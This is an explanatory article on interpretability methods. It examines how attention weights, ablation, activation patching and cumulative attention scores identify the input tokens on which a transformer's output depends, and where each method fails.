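# Using attention weights to choose which input tokens matter to a transformer's output, and where this fails

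## What it means for an input position to matter

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It generates text one piece, or token, at a time by computing a probability for every possible next token, choosing one, appending it to the text and repeating. A prompt can contain many thousands of tokens, but the next one often depends on only a few of them, and people who study or run these models often need to find those few. Attention weights offer a way to try that takes little extra computation, because the model already computes them at every layer. Each weight measures how much one position in the text draws from another, as a share of the total. To judge whether the weights identify the right positions, we need a definition of "right" that doesn't depend on the weights.

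### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A position is a place in the token sequence. "The key to the cabinet" has five positions, and "key" is in the second.

For each token the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, 16 of them in the small research model pythia-1b and 48 in the largest version of GPT-2. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the work of one layer as a sum. For the vector x at position i,

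new xᵢ = old xᵢ + attention update + MLP update

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately, while the attention update brings in information from other positions. Researchers call the running vector at a position the residual stream because every layer adds to it rather than replacing it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes these streams as running in parallel, one per position, each working like an addressable memory that the layers read from and write to.

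After the last layer, the model uses only the stream at the final position to predict the next token. It turns that vector into a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

So whatever the word "key" contributes to the next token has to move from the second position to the fifth. Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions, as Geva and colleagues point out. This is the best reason to look at attention weights, because it means some chain of attention steps connects every influential token to the output. But the chain may have several steps, and none of them needs to have a large weight.

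### The attention formula

Each layer contains several attention heads working side by side, eight in pythia-1b. From the residual stream at every position a head computes three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. (This "key" has nothing to do with the word in the example.) The query at the reading position i, compared with the key at position j, sets the attention weight a = softmax(q·k/√d), or written out:

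aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d), where j and m run from 1 to i

The dot product q·k is large when the two vectors point the same way, and d is their length in numbers. The weights at one reading position sum to 1. The head's output there is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Suppose that a head reading at "cabinet" computes the scores 1, 3, 0, 0 and 1 for the five positions. Exponentiating gives about 2.7, 20.1, 1, 1 and 2.7, which add up to 27.5. Dividing by this sum gives "key" a weight of about 0.73, "The" and "cabinet" about 0.10 each, and the two words between "key" and "cabinet" about 0.04 each. The vector that the head adds to the stream at "cabinet" therefore comes mostly from the value vector of "key".

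The sums stop at i because a mask lets each position read only itself and earlier positions. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) gives a short proof that adding text therefore doesn't change the keys and values of earlier positions at any layer. This lets a model store them in the KV cache and reread them while it generates. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the stored state at each position depends on everything before it. For example, the vectors stored at "cabinet" can carry the fact that the subject was singular, but those stored at "key" can't carry anything about cabinets because "key" comes earlier.

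Some recent models use ordinary attention in only some of their layers. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models used in the experiments in *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), combines ordinary attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running summary instead of a list of past positions. The Gated DeltaNet layers therefore have no weight for each position to read.

### The task, and a measure of effect

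The task is to pick the few of n input positions on which the output depends. This selection can help explain an output. For example, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trace each step of a model's written reasoning to the earlier steps that made it likely. The selection can also guide an intervention. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) locates a model's choice between two software tools in the tokens of the user's request in early layers and in the last token of the prompt in later ones, so an edit has to target the right position at the right layer. Finally, the selection can save memory by identifying stored vectors that a system can delete, as the scores in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) are meant to do.

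All three uses depend on a claim about what would happen if something at a position were different. The way to check such a claim is to make that change, run the model and compare the output with the original.

A clean comparison uses a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses "The key to the cabinet", which should be followed by "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which should be followed by "are". Only one token differs, so any difference between the outputs comes from that token.

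The usual measure is the logit difference:

LD = logit(is) − logit(are)

A positive LD means the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are". Softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total, so LD also equals log p(is) − log p(are), which is the form Yao and colleagues use. Over 192 test pairs, balanced between singular and plural, the fully trained pythia-1b averaged 3.48 in favour of the correct verb, or odds of roughly 32 to 1. The effect of an intervention is the change it makes in LD. Dividing that change by the difference in LD between the two sentences gives a scale on which 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as swapping the word itself.

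*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can reveal parts of the model that work against the right answer, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still treats it as standard. But the logit difference compares only two candidate answers and ignores everything else the model might write. Zhou and colleagues gave eight models a record with a duration of 12 hours, followed by a correction to 18 that referred back to the earlier unit. Hiding the original record made all eight models favour the new value over the old one more strongly, but six of them gave fewer complete answers because they dropped or garbled the unit or failed to stop writing.

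### Ablation, attention knockout and activation patching

Ablation removes part of a model's input or internal state, or replaces it with a neutral value. To ablate the input, an experimenter deletes a token or a longer stretch of text and runs the model again. Wei and colleagues delete one unit of text per run and record how the log probability of each later unit changes, so a text of n units takes about n runs. Attention weights require only a single run, which explains much of their appeal. Inside the network, an experimenter can overwrite a vector with zeros or with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning to the network. Zeros also put the model into states unlike those of any normal run, a problem that *reward-lens* (2026) describes as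 inherent in the method.

Attention knockout leaves the vectors in place and blocks chosen positions from attending to chosen earlier ones. The experimenter sets the score q·k/√d to minus infinity before the softmax, so the attention weight becomes zero. Geva and colleagues applied this to prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". When they blocked the last position from attending to the subject's tokens over a window of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the model's original, correct answer fell by up to 60% in two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J.

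A knockout also disturbs the positions it spares. The remaining weights must still sum to 1, so, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes, they absorb the share of the blocked position. In the worked example above, blocking "key" lifts the weight on "The" from 0.10 to 0.37. For a single head the whole change follows from the deletion formula in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*. If the blocked position had weight a and value vector v, and the head's output was o before and o′ after, then

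o′ − o = (o − v) · a/(1 − a)

The change is small when the weight is small, or when v is close to the head's original output, even if the weight is large. A knockout needs controls because it changes the computation while leaving the input unchanged. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks other kinds of links in the same layers, and *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* repeats its knockout on a second cultural identity in the prompt that is not associated with the item being tested.

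Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run into another. With the minimal pair, the experimenter

1. runs "The keys to the cabinet" and saves the vectors;
2. runs "The key to the cabinet", overwriting the vector at one chosen layer and position with the saved one;
3. reads off the logit difference, and repeats for other layers and positions.

If LD shifts from "is" towards "are", the copied vector carried the subject's grammatical number. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the method traces only what differs between the two inputs. Whatever part of the network represents the fact that a verb comes next works the same way on both sentences, so patching between them will never find it.

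### The input token and its stored state

Before the first layer, the vector at the second position holds little more than the word itself, so patching it amounts to swapping "key" for "keys". After the last layer, patching the second position changes nothing, because the model computes the next token from the fifth position alone. Patching the fifth position at that point flips the verb completely, even though the word there is "cabinet" in both sentences. So somewhere between the first and last layers, information about the subject's number moved from the second position to the fifth.

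An input position can therefore matter in two ways, through its token and through its stored state. The effect of the token is the change in the output when the experimenter replaces or removes it and runs the model again. The effect of the stored state is the change in the output when the experimenter alters or hides the vectors stored at that position and leaves all others unchanged. A token can determine the output even when its stored state is no longer needed, because the vectors at later positions already contain its information.

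Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, measured both on the same prompts. A typical prompt contains a status field and a rule that an order may be cancelled only while its status is pending. Changing the field from "pending" to "shipped" and rerunning the model flips the correct action from cancelling to refusing. Li scored this full flip as 1, then kept the cache from the old prompt and refreshed only the field's keys and values. On Llama-3.1-8B the score was −0.028, meaning the model acted as if the status had never changed. Recomputing everything after the field brought the score to 1.0. While processing the prompt, the model had already computed the conclusion and stored it at later positions, mostly punctuation marks and line breaks. Positions that pick up information from an earlier token and pass it on are called relay positions. In three models, copying the states of the eight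 most influential relay positions recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, against at most 0.035 for eight random later positions.

Li puts the field's own share of the decision at under 1%, which is somewhat too low as a general figure. Refreshing the field alone recovered 0.137 of the decision on Mistral-7B. It recovered all of it on Qwen3-8B when the model wrote out its reasoning first, because the new tokens could attend to the field. A stored state that isn't used in one continuation can therefore be needed in another.

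The evidence from Zhou and colleagues is less one-sided. Their histories contain facts and later updates. In one history, a record says that Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, created the character Abe Sapien, and a later update names a different creator. Answering a question about the earlier records still requires the old link between the character and Mignola. The researchers either hid the stored states of the outdated records or deleted the records from the text and recomputed the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 600 questions about the past.

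| Model | Everything readable | Stored states hidden | Text deleted, rest recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 74.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8 | 80.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0 | 82.3 | 41.3 |

Hiding the stored states lowered accuracy by 6 to 15 points, and deleting the text lowered it by 26 to 56. Deletion also shifts every later token to a new position, but this does not explain the gap. Rebuilding the later states at their original positions left accuracy 20 to 41 points lower than hiding the stored states did. Moving the existing later states without rebuilding them changed accuracy by about a point at most.

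The same asymmetry makes it harder to get a model to forget a passage. Li and colleagues found in their KVEraser work that dropping a harmful passage's stored states while reusing the rest of the cache can fail completely, because the model computed the later states while it could still attend to the passage.

How long a stored state stays useful also depends on the layer. In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) replaced the stored states of an entire prompt from a chosen layer upwards. Qwen3-4B solved 90% of a set of arithmetic problems with the original states, and 88% when the states from layer 30 upwards were replaced with those of meaningless filler in the same chat format. Once the model had generated 25 tokens, replacing the states from layer 27 upwards did similarly little harm, but the model still depended on the prompt's content in lower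 layers. Using zeros instead of filler from layer 30 upwards cut the score to 48%, so a test with zeros alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that the model needed the prompt's content in those layers. The samples were small (100 problems per task) and the models had at most 8 billion parameters.

### Direct and total effect

A position's direct effect is the effect it has on the final position through a single attention step. Its total effect includes every route. In the cabinet sentence, a head at "cabinet", the final position, may read "key" directly. Information from "key" may also arrive indirectly, if a head at "to" reads "key" in an early layer and a head at "cabinet" reads "to" in a later one. Replacing "key" and rerunning the model captures both routes. Blocking the final position from reading "key" in every layer removes only the direct route.

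In Li's experiment, refreshing the field's own states with no written reasoning also isolates a direct effect, because only the deciding position was left to compute. This effect was near zero, whereas Geva and colleagues found a large one with their knockouts. The prompts probably explain the difference. In "Beats Music is owned by", the words that determine which fact about the company is wanted come after its name, so the model cannot work out the answer at the name and has to retrieve it at the end. In the order example, the rule and the status are both available before the decision is due, so the positions after them can combine them early. The weight that the final position places on a token is at most evidence about the direct route. Cumulative attention scores, which add up the attention a position receives from many reading positions, are meant to cover the indirect routes too.

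The literature also uses "direct" for components of the network. Following the causal theorist Judea Pearl, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) defines a component's direct effect as what it adds directly to the final vector. Its indirect effect, through later layers, is the total effect minus the direct effect. Ordinary patching measures only the total. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that if component A affects the output, it may act through B, or it may act on its own while B amplifies the signal, and patching A gives the same result in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them by letting the change in A reach only one chosen receiver. However, the version in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) also lets the components in between respond, and the paper cautions that a high score between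 two heads therefore does not establish direct communication.

### Necessary and sufficient positions

A set of positions is necessary for an output if changing only those positions changes the output. It is sufficient if keeping them fixed preserves the output when everything else changes. Neither property implies the other. In the order example, the rule and the status are each necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. If the prompt gives the status twice, replacing either copy with filler doesn't change the decision, so neither copy is necessary, although either one is sufficient together with the rule. Ablating one position at a time would score both copies near zero, and a selection based on those scores would discard both.

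Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem for components, using logic gates. "Noising" patches vectors from a corrupted input into a clean run, which tests whether a component is necessary. "Denoising" patches clean vectors into a corrupted run, which tests whether it is sufficient. If C fires only when A and B both do, noising one component at a time finds all three, while denoising finds only C. If either A or B is enough to make C fire, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. When an experimenter disables certain heads, backup heads make up for part of the loss. By one estimate they replace about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablation reveals only the remaining 30%.

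Both properties come in degrees. Yao and colleagues take the average logit difference G on the original sentence, its value M after mean ablation of a component, its value S after swapping in that component's activations from the other sentence, and the value G′ on the other sentence itself. Then

necessity = (G − M)/G and sufficiency = (G − S)/(G − G′)

For the attention head that contributes most to agreement in pythia-1b, G is 3.48, M is 1.15, S is −1.25 and G′ is −3.48. The head is therefore 67% necessary and 68% sufficient. Swapping its activations alone makes the model prefer the wrong verb on average, but about a third of the signal reaches the output by other routes.

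## Keeping only the most recent tokens

The simplest way to choose input positions is to keep the last k and ignore the rest. This suffix rule uses no attention weights, so it is the baseline that any attention-based score has to beat. It comes in three forms:

- Truncation deletes everything before the last k tokens and runs the model again on what is left.
- Cache trimming runs the model over the whole text but keeps only the last k stored states, evicting the oldest as each new one arrives.
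- End-only analysis leaves the computation alone, and the researcher patches or probes only the last few positions. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as the topic of the text, from an internal vector.

### What each form loses

Truncating the input loses an early token's information entirely, because the model never processes the token. When the cache is trimmed instead, later positions can take in that information before the token's keys and values are deleted.

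DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, compared truncation and trimming on five models with k = 512. Their prompts gave a secret code, continued with filler and ended by asking for the code. The model had to rank the right code above three others, so guessing would score 25%. With the code just outside the last 512 tokens, accuracy under truncation averaged 24.4%. When trimming had also put the code's own stored state out of reach, accuracy was 32% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 47% for Qwen2.5-3B, 82% for Llama-3.1-8B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. The successful answers must have drawn on states stored at later positions, which fits the relay positions Li found. DeLise and Cromelin did not trace which positions these were.

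The information fades at different rates in different models. When the prompt introduced the code with a longer phrase and the code lay ten tokens outside the window, Glimmer still scored 96% and Mistral 89%, but Llama had dropped to 56% and both Qwen models were near chance. In a harder version, the code lay 32 to 256 tokens outside the window, and an instruction at least a window's length earlier explained how to recognise it. Glimmer averaged 63% and Mistral 40%, and the other three were close to chance.

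Truncation can also remove context needed to interpret the tokens it keeps. When the code was the first token in the window, so the phrase introducing it was cut off, truncation averaged 40% and trimming 96%. Both methods kept the code, but only trimming let the model process it together with the words that identified it as the secret before those words were removed.

*Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) narrows the attention window in deeper layers, on the grounds that lower layers have already carried the content of early tokens forward. It leaves the lower layers unrestricted so that they can do this.

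Analysing only the final tokens relies on the same movement of information. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) lists the final input token among the usual places to probe, and other papers support this choice. In *Monkey Jump* (2026), probes at layer 23 identified the task with 47–57% accuracy from the 30th token before the end and 82–90% from the final token. *Reason to Rote* (2025) used activation patching and found that the last prompt token had the greatest influence on the prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) intervened on the last five tokens in Llama 3.2 1B and found localised effects only at the last one, in the middle layers.

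However, the architecture partly guarantees such results, because the model predicts the next token from the final position alone. Analyzing only the last tokens therefore shows where information ends up, but not which input token supplied it. It can also miss earlier positions that relay information. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) cautions that failing to decode a property at one position does not show that it is absent elsewhere.

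### Why the rule is attractive

The rule requires no computation, and trimming the cache keeps memory constant as the text grows. The most recent tokens are also often enough to predict the next one. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took texts of up to 7,000 tokens and looked for the shortest suffix from which a model still predicted the next token correctly and confidently. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough.

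That figure covers only predictions that the model got right with confidence, and it considers only the top-ranked token. When Vakilian and colleagues required the whole probability distribution to stay close to the original, more cases needed long contexts, and some of the shorter texts needed nearly all of their tokens. Even at the original rate, a 200-token continuation would contain 40 to 50 tokens that need more than the last 96 tokens of context, and getting one of them wrong can spoil what follows.

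Some more elaborate methods also keep recent tokens as a safeguard. *BellowsKV* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), an eviction method, selects tokens by attention but always keeps the first four and last 64 positions of the prompt.

### How attention falls with distance

Attention weights themselves seem to support the rule. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured the weight that a position places on the token d places before it, averaged over all layers and heads and over many positions in Wikipedia text. They expressed the fall relative to a distance of five tokens:

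fall(d) = 1 − mean weight(d) / mean weight(5)

| Distance in tokens | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 45% | 38% |
| 20 | 76% | 67% | 58% |
| 50 | 90% | 85% | 79% |
| 80 | 92% | 90% | 82% |
| 95 | 91% | 87% | 81% |

The mean weight at 80 tokens is 82 to 92% lower than at five. Most of the drop comes within the first 40 to 50 tokens, after which the curve is nearly flat. Dangal and Shakya point out that part of the drop is arithmetic, because the weights at one reading position must sum to 1 however many positions there are.

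Distant tokens can together receive more attention than a nearby token, even when each has a low weight. GPT-2's mean weight is about 0.018 at a distance of five tokens and between 0.0015 and 0.0019 at the distances measured from 50 to 95. The 46 positions in that range together receive roughly 0.075, four times as much as the position five tokens back.

### Why an average cannot justify the rule

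The decay curve describes a typical token at each distance, whereas an output may depend on one untypical token. Suppose that we take 1,000 texts and record the weight one head places on the token 80 positions before the end. In 999 texts that token is filler and its weight is 0.001. In the remaining text it determines whether the verb should be "is" or "are", and its weight is 0.5. The mean is

(999 × 0.001 + 0.5) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0015

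which is also GPT-2's measured mean at that distance. Now let the token add 6 times its weight to the logit difference LD, let the other tokens that this head reads add nothing, and let the rest of the model contribute −1. Dropping the token changes LD by 0.006 in each of the 999 texts. In the last text LD goes from +2 to −1, and the model picks the wrong verb. The average change over all the texts is 0.009, which looks negligible. Negation at the start of a sentence, a verb's distant subject and a name mentioned early on can all produce this pattern.

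Dangal and Shakya's own retrieval test also shows that the curve is a poor guide to any particular token. Each prompt contained four facts with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, the success rate rose from 36% to 84% in OPT-1.3B and from 36% to 59% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, while mean attention fell by 70% and 81% respectively. The added distance probably didn't itself improve retrieval, because the longer prompts also put more space between the competing facts, but the low average attention did not prevent retrieval. Dangal and Shakya emphasize the gap between the two models more, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest, because OPT-1.3B has both slower decay and better retrieval, as one would expect if decay did matter. Their separate experiment, which adds a bias to the attention scores, tests causation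 more directly.

Average benchmark scores can hide the same problem. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) let each position in a range of models read only 64 positions, the first four and the 60 most recent. They kept the first four because models break down when the first tokens are evicted. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the restricted models kept 99% of their original average score. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 75.6% to zero. A written solution repeatedly uses numbers from the question, which are soon more than 64 tokens back. Widening the window to 512 raised the score only to 41.7%.

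### Sliding-window layers

Some models are built with sliding-window attention layers, in which each position can read only itself and the w − 1 positions before it. The model in *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) uses these layers throughout, with w = 4,096.

Stacking layers extends their reach. In "The key to the cabinet" with w = 3, the fifth token, "cabinet", can attend to "to", "the" and itself, but not to "key". However, the first layer can move some information from "key" to the position of "to", and the second layer can then move it from there to "cabinet". Two layers therefore reach four positions back, as far as the first word, although each layer reaches only two.

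The general result follows by induction, as *LT2* (2026) proves for a layer that the model applies repeatedly. If the states entering a layer depend on tokens up to R positions back, a position that reads w − 1 places back can depend on tokens up to R + (w − 1) back. Starting from R = 0, L layers reach

L × (w − 1)

positions back, or roughly L times w. Jiang and colleagues give a theoretical span of about 131,000 tokens for Mistral's 32 layers.

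This is an upper limit on what could influence the output, and a model may use much less of the input. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, hid a five-digit number in filler text and asked Mistral 7B to repeat it. The model succeeded in all 72 trials where the number was at most 4,089 tokens from the end, and failed in all 62 where it was 4,098 or more tokens away. When they turned off the window and kept the same weights, the model found the number at every tested position in prompts of 8,000 tokens, so the window caused the failures.

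These results look inconsistent with DeLise and Cromelin's, in which Mistral recovered a code from outside a much smaller window. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. Mistral needed only enough information to favour the right one of four single-token codes in their task, while repeating a number requires all five digits. DeLise and Cromelin also used a version of Mistral fine-tuned to follow instructions, whereas the results here come from the base model.

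MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective reach is proportional to the window size w, regardless of depth. *what i've been reading* (2025), a set of reading notes, lays out the steps. Suppose each layer keeps a share α of the old vector and takes 1 − α from attention. Information from d positions back needs at least about d/w attention steps, and each step multiplies its strength by 1 − α, so its influence shrinks as (1 − α)^(d/w). With α = 0.9, it falls to 1% at a distance of 2w. This calculation counts only one route through the layers. In a 32-layer model, two attention steps can occur in any of 496 pairs of layers, and the number of routes grows with depth, so depth should still help somewhat. The argument also assumes that a head spreads its attention evenly over the window, but a trained head can concentrate on the one position that matters.

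Newer designs mix in full-attention layers, where each position can attend directly to any earlier one, so information from distant tokens doesn't have to pass through many sliding-window layers. Muse Glimmer has one full-attention layer after every three sliding-window layers, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model with a similar pattern. Replacing three quarters of that model's full-attention layers with sliding-window layers still lowered its performance until its designers gave the sliding-window layers more and larger heads.

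### A test for a particular prompt

If the suffix rule holds, changing a word before the last k tokens should not affect the model's output. Anyone with access to the model's logits can check this.

1. Make a minimal pair by replacing an early word that might matter with one of the same type and the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on both full prompts and compare the logit difference between the two answers of interest. Comparing sampled text is less reliable, because sampling varies from run to run and the logits can shift a long way before the top answer changes.
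3. Replace an unimportant word at a similar distance, to see how much the output moves after any edit at all.
4. If the first edit moves the output much more than the second, truncation to the last k tokens is unsafe for this prompt. To find out whether cache trimming is safe, process both versions in full, evict all but the last k states from each cache and compare the outputs again. If most of the difference remains, later positions have kept the information.

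If replacing an early word barely changes the output, the rest of the early text may still matter. The word itself may matter too, if the prompt repeats its information elsewhere. A broader check compares the model's next-token probabilities given the full text with those given only the last 32 tokens. Vakilian and colleagues use this check to detect predictions that need long context. A large difference shows that something earlier matters, and single-word replacements can then locate it.

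## Scoring positions by cumulative attention

A cumulative attention score ranks input positions by how much attention they receive, so a token can rank highly at any distance from the end. *SpAtten* (2020), a design for running transformers more efficiently, used such a score to discard tokens partway through a model. The reasoning was that a position with a large weight has more influence on a head's output. In general, the score of position j is

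Sⱼ = Σ aᵢⱼ, summed over the chosen reading positions i, heads and layers

Anyone building such a score has to choose the reading positions, decide how to combine heads and layers, correct for two known biases, and decide where to cut the ranking. An invented example makes the differences visible. The input is "The keys to the cabinet", preceded by the start token that many models place before any text. Four heads read from the last position with these weights:

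| | start | The | keys | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | .60 | .02 | .03 | .05 | .10 | .20 |
| Head 2 | .55 | .05 | .05 | .05 | .10 | .20 |
| Head 3 | .70 | .02 | .03 | .05 | .05 | .15 |
| Head 4 | .10 | .02 | .80 | .02 | .02 | .04 |
| Sum | 1.95 | .11 | .91 | .17 | .27 | .59 |
| Maximum | .70 | .05 | .80 | .05 | .10 | .20 |

The next word should be "are", so a good score should pick out "keys".

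### Choosing the reading positions

The narrowest choice is the final position, since the model predicts the next token from there. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, use it in an eviction method called TOVA. Each time the model generates a token, TOVA averages the newest position's weights over the H heads of a layer and evicts the stored state with the lowest average:

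TOVA score: sⱼ = (1/H) Σₕ aₙⱼ, where n is the newest position

The drawback is that the attention at one position is used to predict only one token. If the answer to a question begins with "The", the attention used to predict that word may reveal little about which tokens determine the name that follows.

To cover every token in the generated answer, attention should be read from the last position of the prompt through the second-to-last position of the answer, because each position predicts the next token. This requires generating the answer first. *Speculative Prefill* (2025) reduces the computation by having a smaller model generate a few tokens ahead and averaging the attention from those tokens.

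SnapKV needs no generated text. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SnapKV*, read from an observation window consisting of the last w positions of the prompt:

SnapKV score: sⱼ = Σ aᵢⱼ, for i from n − w + 1 to n

The researchers used windows of 16 to 64 positions. To test whether attention from the end of a prompt predicts which tokens the model will attend to later, they took dialogues with prompts of more than 3,000 tokens and responses of more than 512. The last 128 prompt positions gave high weights to mostly the same tokens as the response did, and the overlap stayed high through four successive blocks of 128 generated tokens. The selected tokens changed when the researchers gave a different instruction for the same document, so a selection made for one question may not suit another. These tests show that attention in the window predicts later attention, but they don't show that it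 predicts which tokens the output depends on, which would be a stronger result.

Chari and Van Durme (2025) point out in *Compactor* that scoring tokens by the attention they receive from a window of the last few positions works especially well when the window contains the question. If a system has to select tokens from a document before any question arrives, there is no reason to expect attention from the document's last few positions to identify the important tokens better than attention from any others.

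The widest choice is every position from j onwards. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *H2O*, introduced this score for eviction, and Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, write it as

H2O score: sⱼ = Σ aᵢⱼ, for i from j to n

*DepthKV* (Dehghanighobadi and Fischer, 2026) starts the sum at j + 1, which leaves out the attention a position gives to itself. H2O keeps a running total for each stored position. When the cache is full, it evicts the position with the lowest total outside a set of recent positions, which it always keeps. Zhang and colleagues found that totals based only on past attention worked as well as totals that also included future attention, which isn't available during generation.

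Summing the attention a token receives from all positions also helps explain an output, since it can reveal indirect routes, through other positions, that the final position's weights miss. However, the total includes attention that served other purposes. For example, a token that helped only to predict the word right after it keeps its score for the rest of the text.

The choice of reading positions also affects how much computation scoring takes. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, note that modern implementations such as FlashAttention never store the full matrix of attention weights. A program therefore has to recompute the weights for the chosen reading positions. With 10,000 tokens, that means 10,000 weights per head for the final position, at most 320,000 for a window of 32 positions, and about 50 million for all positions.

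### Combining heads

Summing the attention weights across heads gives the same ranking as averaging them. In the example, the sum ranks the start token first (1.95), followed by "keys" (.91), "cabinet" (.59), "the" (.27), "to" (.17) and "The" (.11). Taking the maximum across heads instead puts "keys" first (.80), followed by the start token (.70), "cabinet" (.20) and "the" (.10), with "The" and "to" tied at .05.

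Summing attention across heads can give a position a high score because many heads attend to it a little, while taking the maximum counts only the head that attends to it most. Head 4 supplies .80 of the .91 that "keys" receives. If the layer had two more heads like head 1, "cabinet" would overtake "keys" by .99 to .97, even though head 4's weights would be unchanged. Even a small model such as pythia-1b has 128 heads, so a sum can easily obscure the one that matters. Adding any number of heads like head 1 would not change the order under the maximum. But a single head that always attends to the preceding word would put that word near the top of every ranking based on maxima.

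There is some evidence for taking the maximum over attention heads rather than the mean. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested MACS, a score that uses the maximum, with Llama-3.1-8B on 350 questions about short passages. MACS reached 0.601, where 1 would mean that the tokens of the correct answer ranked above all others in the passage. Replacing the maximum with the mean lowered this to 0.570.

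Eviction methods can also avoid combining heads. H2O and SnapKV let each head keep its own selection of tokens, because each head has its own stored keys and values. Oren and colleagues found in preliminary tests that TOVA worked better when it averaged attention across a layer's heads than when each head chose separately. Explaining an output, however, usually requires one list of tokens, so separate selections have to be merged.

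### Combining layers

The simplest way to combine layers is again to add their weights. This treats a weight of 0.1 in the first layer as equal to a weight of 0.1 in the last, which is doubtful. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer removed low-scoring tokens from one layer at a time and found that this did the most damage in particular layers. Those layers differed between models and datasets, so no fixed set of layers could be given more weight in every case.

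Adding also ignores the layers below, where "to" may already have picked up information from "keys". Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced, tries to trace attention back to the input tokens. Let W be the matrix of one layer's attention weights, averaged over heads, with a row for each reading position. Rollout computes

A = ½W + ½I for each layer, and R = A(L) · … · A(2) · A(1) for L layers

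The identity matrix I stands for the residual stream. The last row of R contains the scores of the input tokens as read from the last position.

Multiplying the matrices adds up all routes through the layers, weighting each route by the product of its steps. Suppose "to" gives "keys" a weight of 0.4 in the first layer, and the last position gives "to" a weight of 0.5 in the second layer but gives "keys" no weight in any layer. Summing the last position's weights gives "keys" a score of zero, while rollout gives it (½ × 0.5) × (½ × 0.4) = 0.05 through this route.

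Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on subject–verb agreement with a six-layer model. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token, measured the change in the probability of the correct verb form, and compared the resulting ranking with the attention scores. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. Attention flow, a variant that treats weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow to each token, reached 0.70. On a sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each token. The improvement was much smaller, from a correlation of 0.09 for raw attention to 0.13 for rollout.

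These models were encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Models that generate text are decoders, which have a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that the mask biases rollout towards the first tokens. This bias can be severe because the first position can attend only to itself, so any score that reaches it stays there. If every later position gives it a weight of 0.6 in every layer, each layer moves ½ × 0.6 = 0.3 of the remaining score there. After 16 layers, all the other tokens together hold 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3% of the total.

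Rollout has performed poorly in tests on decoders. *AtMan* (2023) adapted it to a decoder that also takes images, and large artefacts appeared at the last two image patches, possibly because of the mask. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which manipulates attention and measures the change in the output. In the MACS test, rollout scored 0.147, barely above the 0.113 for random scores. Researchers still use rollout, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets it only as a summary of the attention matrices, not as the exact path of information through the model.

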